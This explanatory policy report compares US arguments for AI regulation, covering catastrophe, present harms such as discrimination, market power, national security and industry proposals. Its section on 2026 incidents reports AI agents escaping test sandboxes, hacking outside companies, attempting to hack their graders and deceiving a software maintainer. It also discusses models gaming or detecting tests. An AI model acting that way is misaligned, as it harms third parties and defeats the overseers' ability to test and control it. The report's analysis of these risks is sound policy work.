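# How pro-regulation positions on AI differ: catastrophe, present harms, market power, national security and the industry's own proposals

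## What people mean when they say AI should be regulated

AI regulation is the law governing how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The European Union has a general statute, the AI Act. The United States had no equivalent in June 2025. That month, the Congressional Research Service found in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that recent Congresses had passed mostly narrow provisions and no law giving federal bodies broad authority over AI.

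Americans who want more AI regulation want it for different reasons, and five positions recur. Catastrophe-focused regulation aims to prevent rare, very large harms from advanced AI, such as mass-casualty weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems. Harms-focused regulation aims to stop or compensate harms that AI already causes, including discrimination, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and injury to children. Market-power regulation would limit the control a few firms have over AI, its inputs and the people who depend on it. Security-focused regulation would keep AI capabilities from hostile states and inform the government about those capabilities. Industry-favoured regulation is what leading AI companies draft, endorse or lobby for. Because this last category is defined by who supports a rule rather than why, it can overlap with the other four.

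### Two meanings of "safety"

Supporters of very different laws all say they want AI to be safe. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a press guide to the field's factions, "AI safety" once referred to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This is ordinary product safety, the kind expected of a blender or a dialysis machine. Among researchers who worry about existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction, the phrase came to mean preventing that outcome. *Alignment and safety, part one*, a history of the term by a long-time member of that community, quotes the writer's 2021 doctoral thesis, which said "AI safety" had until recently been the usual name for technical work on reducing existential risk.

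The two meanings point to different laws. Established industries answer safety failures with investigations, lawsuits and penalties, and JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* predicts that AI will come to follow the same pattern. People who fear an accident that kills millions, or everyone, cannot accept this approach because it relies on accidents happening first.

People also disagree about whether AI itself can be unsafe. *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, an essay on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that a general-purpose technology is neither safe nor unsafe and that only its applications can be. The essay concedes that a badly built aeroplane is dangerous even with a skilled pilot. People who fear advanced models think AI is like that aeroplane, dangerous because of how it is built, so they want rules for the companies that build it as well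 as for its users.

In the September 2026 edition of *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics, Higher Ground Institute director Kate Gage lists four meanings that political groups give to "safety". It means extinction risk to one camp, bias and discrimination to another, and child safety to President Trump's populist supporters. The investors and officials whom Gage calls the Tech Right take it to mean disguised regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. People also disagree about "accountability", which some use to mean tests of models and others use to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas.

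Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* distinguishes safety, which concerns things that may fail by themselves, from security, which concerns attacks by an adversary. Lawmakers also use "AI" loosely, for anything from a simple algorithm to the most complex systems, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) criticises them for it. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, suggested naming the specific issue: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

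### The legal tools

Nine tools account for most of what the five positions propose.

- Disclosure rules make companies reveal information about their systems. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, suggest training data, internal test results and risk-management practices. The EU's AI Act also contains a duty to report incidents, though Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds important limits in it.
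- Audits bring in an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices. Arnold and Toner would add a public overseer of the auditors, like the board that supervises the accountants of US public companies.
- Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a powerful model, until a government body permits it.
- A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It leaves the choice of steps largely to the company, and a court or regulator judges afterwards whether they were enough.
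- Liability rules settle who pays for harm. They also work in advance, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful.
- Bans on uses leave the technology legal and forbid particular applications of it, or forbid them to particular people, as in proposals to limit minors' access to chatbots.
- Antitrust law lets governments block mergers and act against firms that abuse a dominant position, in extreme cases by breaking them up.
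- Export controls restrict which foreign countries and persons may receive a technology. The best-known ones in AI cover advanced chips.
- Preemption is a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject. It regulates nobody by itself. If Congress preempts state laws and puts little in their place, the result is less regulation; if it sets a strict national standard, the result may be more.

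These tools can overlap in practice. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asked AI companies to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other partners, and stated that it created no mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models made by the AI company Anthropic, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) treats the controls as the mandatory licensing that the order had ruled out. Strictly, an export control does not require a company to get a licence to release a model domestically, but these controls led to American customers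 losing access for 18 days too.

### Four questions that separate the positions

Suppose a bank sorts job applications with an AI tool that ranks women lower than equally qualified men. A software firm made the tool using another company's general-purpose model. People who favour regulation can disagree about this case in four ways.

Supporters of regulation disagree about which harm matters most. Some see the harm to the bank's applicants as the central problem of AI policy, while others see it as real but minor compared with an engineered pandemic.

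Proposals differ on whom the law should bind. It could bind the developer of the underlying model, or the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use (here the bank). Catastrophe-focused proposals concentrate on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, known as frontier models. A law can also bind a whole firm, whatever the product, or set rules for a market.

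Proposals to regulate AI differ on when the rules should apply. Ex ante rules apply before a product is released and might require a firm to test its software for bias. Ex post rules apply after harm has occurred and might let an applicant rejected by the software sue. Ex ante rules rely on predictions rather than the facts of an actual case, which is a weakness unless the harm is one that no court can repair.

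People who want AI regulated disagree about who should regulate it. Senator Michael Bennet proposed a new federal agency for AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested similar ideas to Congress. Other lawmakers of both parties preferred to fund existing agencies. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, supported some kind of AI body but warned that big companies can easily capture an agency that issues licences. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) describes this dispute. The other candidates for regulating AI are states, courts, security officials and the companies themselves.

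The table gives each position's typical answers. All of them have exceptions.

| Position | Which harm | Whom the law binds | When it applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe-focused | Mass-casualty weapons, loss of control | Frontier developers | Mainly before release | A specialist public body, with independent evaluators |
| Harms-focused | Discrimination, deepfakes, injury to children | Deployers and makers of products | Before use and after harm | Existing agencies, states and courts |
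| Market-power | Control of AI by a few firms | Whole firms and markets | Before mergers, after abuses | Competition authorities and courts |
| Security-focused | Hostile states gaining or using AI capabilities | Frontier developers, chip makers, exporters | Before export or release | Federal security and trade agencies |
| Industry-favoured | Varies by company; often catastrophic misuse | Mostly frontier developers | Often before release, under the company's own safety plan | Often one federal authority, with much testing left to companies |

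### Published maps of the camps

Several writers have sorted the people in this debate into camps. None of the four classifications compared here has a separate category for each of the five positions, and the gaps in each are partly due to its purpose.

Writing for the legal publication Lawfare in August 2024, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology divided the debate into two camps: "doomers", who fear existential catastrophe, and "ethicists", who stress harms already under way, such as surveillance and the working conditions of data labourers. Some ethicists call the existential fears hype, or a trick companies use to distract from their products' effects. Many doomers treat present harms as trivial by comparison. Arnold and Toner wanted the two camps to stop fighting and jointly back measures such as audits, incident tracking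 and clearer liability, and a two-way division suits that purpose. It has no camp for people whose main concern is market power. National security hawks appear only as people many doomers align with, and the big technology companies appear as the common opponent, so a company that lobbies for rules doesn't fit.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders count three camps in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay they wrote before the EU had settled its AI Act. Their "doomsayers" and "reformers" match Arnold and Toner's pair. They add the "warriors", who talk about terrorists, criminals and competition with China. This camp includes both people with genuine security concerns and people who stand to profit, such as AI executives who ask for rules that start-ups would struggle to afford. It therefore combines security-focused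 regulation with regulation the industry favours. Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers, but they propose rules that limit corporate power and a publicly run AI developer. These proposals amount to a market-power position, which their list leaves out.

A third map, Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, began as a talk for journalists new to the subject and covers events up to December 2025. Justen looks for groups with shared beliefs, comradeship and institutions such as conferences and funders. He finds four: an AI safety tribe, an ethics and bias tribe that has merged into a wider left-leaning opposition to AI, a Tech Right that wants faster development, and a populist "MAGA base" that distrusts large technology companies. He discloses that his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work and so a participant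 in the debate he describes. He deliberately leaves out China hawks. He argues that nearly everyone in Washington wants to beat China, and that some use this aim to justify strict controls on chip exports while others use it to justify liberal chip sales. That is a fair reason not to call the hawks a tribe, but a reader with only this map could not have linked the Commerce Department's action of June 2026 to any of its groups.

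The most detailed of the four is the Higher Ground Institute's guide, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), in its post-election edition, updated on November 6, 2026. It names the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists, the last of whom work on bill text and stay out of campaigns. The AI Populists are a useful addition because they hold that the problem is who controls AI, not the technology, yet a widely used tracker of campaign money files them under "pro-safety" together with people who worry about catastrophe. The guide has no security faction. The Higher Ground Institute exists to help progressive organisations adopt new technology, and its guide draws finer distinctions on the left, where it separates ethics advocates from populists, than among officials concerned with defence and trade.

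All four maps also treat the safety camp as one group, though Justen and Gage both note disagreements within it. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides it by policy into a side that tends to support voluntary commitments by companies and a side that wants binding standards like those for medicines. *AI discourse analyzed* found a similar split when it grouped about 740 accounts on X by AI-written summaries of their posts. Two of its five clusters were a "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" and the "High P(doom)ers", who put a high probability on disaster. None of the five cluster names refers to discrimination, market power or national security, perhaps because the sample came from one social network.

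### Opponents, and people who hold several positions

Opponents of new regulation say it would slow innovation, help China and protect established companies from start-ups that cannot afford to comply. *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (Rinehart, 2024) argues that a society that holds back a technology for fear of its risks forgoes gains in productivity and quality of life while it waits.

Who supports regulation and who opposes it depends on what counts as regulation. Mehlman and Perault divide the field into regulation "optimists" and "skeptics". Perault is head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds AI start-ups. They class both that firm and the Open Markets Institute, a centre of the movement for stronger antitrust enforcement, as skeptics because both had warned a UK parliamentary inquiry that large AI companies could turn regulation to their own advantage.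 But the Open Markets Institute wants the state to act harder against dominant firms, so this report treats it as a supporter of regulation aimed at market power.

These positions are better for classifying arguments than people, because one group can hold several of them at once. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes right-wing populists as worried about lost jobs, power in the hands of a tiny elite, and children. Justen finds that the safety camp's concerns now range from engineered pandemics to job loss and child safety. A single policy can also serve two positions. Limits on chip exports are mostly about competition with China, but Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that they also become a safety measure once people see them as a way to slow the development of the most powerful systems.

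Some pro-regulation positions are hard to reconcile. The Internet Governance Project objects that many leading figures believe both that AI development must slow down under international control and that the United States must win a race against China. The objection has force against anyone who wants a worldwide slowdown without China's participation, but less against someone who wants to keep a lead so that there is time for caution.

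Party is a poor guide to people's views on AI regulation. In March, Sanders and Schneier wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had clarified the ideological alignments. By August they were less clear. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that New York's centrist Democratic governor had paused data-centre construction for a year while a progressive state senator pressed for more, and that a conservative group with Tea Party roots was protesting against data centres in defiance of the White House.

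## The case for regulating to prevent catastrophe

Supporters of catastrophe-focused regulation argue that AI systems are gaining capabilities fast while developers' methods for controlling them remain imperfect. They add that some of the possible harms would be irreversible, and that competition discourages any single company from slowing down to reduce the danger. They conclude that governments should set rules before harm occurs and aim them at the few companies that build frontier models.

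### The four claims

The claim about speed rests mostly on AI's current role in building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei fears that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

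Independent testing supports a milder version of Amodei's account. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed, and the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged the advance roughly in line with the existing trend, and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The test came before most of the period Amodei describes, so it does not contradict him.

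Control is largely a matter of alignment, which AISI (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and stays within the limits it has been given. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay first written for Anthropic staff, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if methods that work on today's models fail on stronger ones, for example because people can no longer check the models' work. Alignment is also hard to measure. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game those tests.

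The irreversible harms include deaths on a scale that no compensation could repair, from an engineered pandemic to human extinction. They also include permanently losing the ability to correct or switch off an AI system. Advocates often compare AI with nuclear power. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that the United States did not wait for a reactor to melt down before it built an independent regulator. But the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress created a separate regulator only in 1974, thirteen years after an accident at an experimental reactor in Idaho killed three operators. Civilian reactors did need a federal licence from the start, so the comparison supports regulating early more than it supports having an independent regulator early.

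The claim about competition describes a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it. All the companies might prefer a collective slowdown to a race. But each has a reason to race whatever the others do, because it gains by going ahead if they slow down and loses by stopping if they race. In June 2026 Anthropic said that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, Gizmodo reported, but the company continued building models.

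Events since then show that the pressure is strong but not absolute. According to Axios, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that a security breach in July had forced the company to pause model training, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some training to improve safety. A company can evidently slow down on its own for a while after a scare, but supporters of regulation doubt that it could do so for long, or that its least cautious rival would do so at all.

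### Why supporters do not rely on lawsuits

Liability makes a company careful only up to the value of what it has to lose. Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion, about the value of Anthropic after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, released a model that caused $10 trillion of damage (an illustrative figure, not a forecast). Even if courts took everything the company was worth, the victims would still be $8.25 trillion short.

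The shortfall also weakens the company's incentive to prevent the disaster. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of this disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected benefit to society is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The expected benefit to the company's owners is at most 1% of $1.75 trillion, or $17.5 billion, since they cannot lose more than the company is worth. If the measure costs $50 billion, society should want it, but the owners would lose money by paying for it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

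How much the example proves depends on the size of the damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company worth $1.75 trillion could pay for that, but a start-up worth $5 billion could not. The threat of lawsuits would therefore still somewhat deter the larger company, provided the victims could prove whose agents were responsible. Compulsory insurance would cover some of the damage that a smaller company couldn't pay for, although insurers have limited capital too. There might be no court to hear the case after a catastrophe that killed most people.

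Rules that apply before harm occurs avoid this problem because they do not depend on collecting damages. A regulator can require a test or block a release while the company is still solvent.

The rules apply to developers because developers make most of the choices that determine the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them. The risk of losing control depends on how they train a model, how well they can inspect its workings, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. A bank or hospital that uses the finished model can do little about any of this. Because frontier models are so expensive, only a few companies make them, and a regulator can supervise those companies closely while leaving thousands of smaller ones alone.

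American rules for American developers do not cover Chinese companies. The Internet Governance Project points out that these companies compete by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and that one of them, Moonshot AI, released the world's largest such model in July 2026. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Supporters therefore tend to treat domestic rules as a first step towards an international agreement.

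### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during tests. OpenAI was the first, revealing on July 21 that its agents had left a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, Axios reported. Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he considers the episode serious because the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and also tried to hack the system that graded them. Republican senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and sent the company 16 questions ahead of a planned Senate investigation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

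On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own. The testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had connected them to the internet. A fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some relevant records, and that staff noticed the omission while assembling material to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity, which suggests that such incidents are rare. The fourth incident is also modest evidence for outside review, since preparing for one exposed an incident that the company's own search had missed.

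The best-documented case comes from AISI, which ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) shows that nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the most severe case, the model tried to get malicious code into real software and to deceive its maintainer. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found that it had caused no real-world harm.

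The conditions were unusually permissive, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and ran Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The 10 runs in 122 therefore don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Human error also played a large part in the incidents Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The technology writer Glyn Moody (2026) objects to calling such agents "rogue", because the word treats software as a person and obscures the real issues.

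A more innocent explanation of the AISI case is that the model believed its targets were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by recreating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 did often reason that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. The findings weaken the innocent explanation but do not rule it out, since the recreated targets really were simulated.

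These incidents are good evidence that developers' control is imperfect, but much weaker evidence about irreversible harm, because people noticed the attacks and dealt with them. All of them happened during testing, so a law that applied only when a company released a model to the public would have come too late. The public also can't count on companies to disclose incidents promptly, and supporters of mandatory incident reporting have a clear example of this. Moody describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks. The company seems to have known about it for many months before it became public.

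### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of catastrophic risk. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had been off for eleven months on contractors' chats. The usual argument for having outsiders check is that a safeguard can exist in a company's policy and be missing in practice.

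Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, found that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

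Opponents of urgent rules can cite this finding as the best available outside opinion that current risk is low. Supporters can answer that if limited capabilities are what keep people safe, that protection shrinks with each stronger model. The supporters' argument seems stronger for lawmakers, because a statute takes time to pass and will mostly govern models that do not exist yet. But it assumes that safeguards will not improve as fast as capabilities, which the review could not establish.

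The reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and say it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions.

In November METR published further work based on much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential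 information that could accelerate other AI developers. That reason is defensible, even on safety grounds, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the conclusions. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company being reviewed decides what others may see. A law could give that decision to a public body, or at least let the body read the unredacted version.

### Conditional rules or a prohibition

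People who accept the whole catastrophe argument still disagree about what the law should do. Some would let companies keep building more capable models as long as they tested them and reported incidents, and would let a public authority block any model it judged too dangerous. Others want a halt, or a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all intellectual work.

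The division was already visible in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, answered in *Time* that a pause was not enough and "we need to shut it all down." The Center for AI Safety then gathered signatures for a one-sentence statement, quoted by Justen: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed it. Because the statement recommended no policy, people who disagreed about policy could still sign it.

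The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, another Future of Life Institute project, is much more specific. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They would lift it only once most scientists agreed that the work could proceed safely and under control, and only with "strong public buy-in". Under these terms, the prohibition would stay in place without strong public support even if every scientist judged a superintelligent system safe. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter described the statement, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right.

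"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints the text and gives a rough count of the signatures, with about 10% of Anthropic's staff signing, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signers were a small but senior minority that included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

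Mowshowitz praises the wording because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dislikes it for much the same reason. In comments Mowshowitz quotes, Soares writes that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed about it in this way. He also doubts that security measures or oversight could contain a system that had begun to improve itself in earnest.

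In September the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state frontier laws took a position between the letter and a ban. In an appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to "immediately establish" an agreed framework for pacing and keep it until progress on safety had overtaken the race for capabilities.

Amodei's three-step plan is the fullest version of the conditional approach from inside the industry. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic has committed to this whether or not others follow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help because the law makes some coordination between competitors difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian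 ones. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling systems that can. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

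The two wings disagree about whether the lessons from that kind of study will apply to much stronger systems. If they will, slow and supervised progress produces knowledge that makes the next step safer, and a long halt would give up some of that knowledge. If they won't, even careful progress only brings the field closer to a system that nobody can test safely. The same disagreement affects how people in the safety camp see Anthropic. Justen reports that many people close to Yudkowsky consider the company hypocritical for building what it warns about. Its defenders reply that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research, set standards that rivals feel pressure to match, and warn about the dangers with authority.

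Supporters of an international halt have drafted a full agreement to delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely. They acknowledge that the world would give up some benefits of AI and the United States would give up its lead. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, industry and financial markets would bear costs, and the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. Their plan is harder to start domestically than conditional rules are, because a ban in one country would mostly move the work elsewhere, so other countries would have to join from the beginning.

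By September 2026, both approaches had support in the US Senate. LaCasse reported that Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse also reported that Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly.

### Guessed probabilities and measured capabilities

The most common objection to this case is that the probabilities are guesses, and some of the people who publish them agree. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, called his figures on how AI development might go "just my guesses" in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. Soares gives two ranges that do not overlap. Amodei rejects any fixed probability because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. That is a sensible answer to fatalism, but it does not help a legislator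 decide when a rule should apply.

Supporters of conditional rules take a more practical approach and tie the rule to something people can measure. For example, if tests show that a model can give substantial help in making a biological weapon, specified duties begin, whatever anyone believes about extinction. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal of this type, would have developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that the leading companies should test for such capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause development if they found "sufficiently dangerous" ones. The agreement is impressive, but "sufficiently" leaves open how dangerous a capability must be, and experts are most likely to differ on that.

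Capability triggers let people with very different estimates of the risk support the same rule. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% can both want a model that helps to build weapons kept off the market. The triggers still require judgement, because somebody must decide which capabilities count and how much of each is too much. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) gives an example. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear, so an engineer who clicks "accept" on thousands of changes a day might or might not meet them.

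Tests can also become too easy. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic has acknowledged that its most concrete tests of automated research have begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer register increases in ability, and that it is less confident than before that its models fall below the threshold. When tests stop registering differences, two informed parties can disagree about whether the same models have crossed a threshold. METR, for example, found in November that the models may already have crossed the early-warning line. At present the company also sets the thresholds itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for both automated research and novel biological and chemical weapons among its changes from the previous edition. A statute could at least prevent a company from changing its own thresholds.

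Loss of control is harder to measure than help with weapons, because the danger depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" safety is premature. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment.

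A law with capability triggers must therefore specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Poor tests favour release if a company may go ahead unless a regulator proves danger, but they can turn a conditional rule into a ban if the company must first prove safety.

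## The case for regulating harms that AI causes now

Supporters of harms-focused regulation argue that AI already harms people, that the victims are identifiable, and that a known company built or used the system in each case. Their argument does not depend on predicting what future models will do. Civil-rights, consumer-protection and product-liability law has dealt with similar injuries for decades, so lawmakers can extend it instead of starting from scratch.

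### The reply to the pause letter

The founding text of this position is *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), which rejected the Future of Life Institute's pause letter three days after its publication in March 2023. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Gebru and her colleagues objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical minds and ignored harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the spread of synthetic media. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, their co-author Margaret Mitchell called ignoring active harms a privilege.

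The four authors traced these harms to decisions that companies make for profit. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted the law to make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants at automated borders and artists whose work companies had taken.

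These critics underestimated AI's abilities. They called powerful digital minds imaginary, and three years later AI agents were breaking into companies' computers. Their legal argument still holds, because a person wrongly denied a loan by software has the same complaint whether the software is crude or advanced.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, restates the position now that "safety" has become the dominant word in AI policy. Frontier developers' safety frameworks set triggers for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but Silva finds that most, with the exceptions of Nvidia's and Cohere's, set none for racial discrimination. Silva also used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers by their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 it classed as safety research, eight mentioned race. The method exaggerates how little safety research deals with race, because each paper went into a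 single category and the definition of "ethics" already included discrimination. But only 254 papers in the whole collection, about 0.4%, focused on race, regardless of how safety and ethics are divided. Whether talk of catastrophe is to blame is disputed separately.

### Discrimination

Some of the best evidence of discrimination by software in real use comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future cost and treated it as a measure of need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting the error would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra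 care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested for hiring bias by attaching different names to more than 500 real résumés and having three language models rank them against job descriptions. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* found that the models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and names associated with women in 11.1%. This laboratory study cannot show how many applicants have lost jobs this way.

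Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) found that three commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These programs did not identify suspects, and face analysis has improved since. But in January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for theft after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The city settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

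The evidence is much better on whether AI discriminates than on how often it does. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The researchers broadly agreed that the field needs more evidence from studies of people, but reported that limited money, time and access to participants made such studies difficult. Most evaluations still test models without observing anyone who uses them or is subject to their decisions.

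US employment law already covers much of this. Since 1971, courts have been able to hold an employer liable for a test that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, unless the test is related to the job. Suppose the hiring tool at the bank described earlier shortlists 30% of men and 18% of women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% threshold that federal agencies have long used as a rough sign of discrimination, so the bank would have to justify the tool as job-related.

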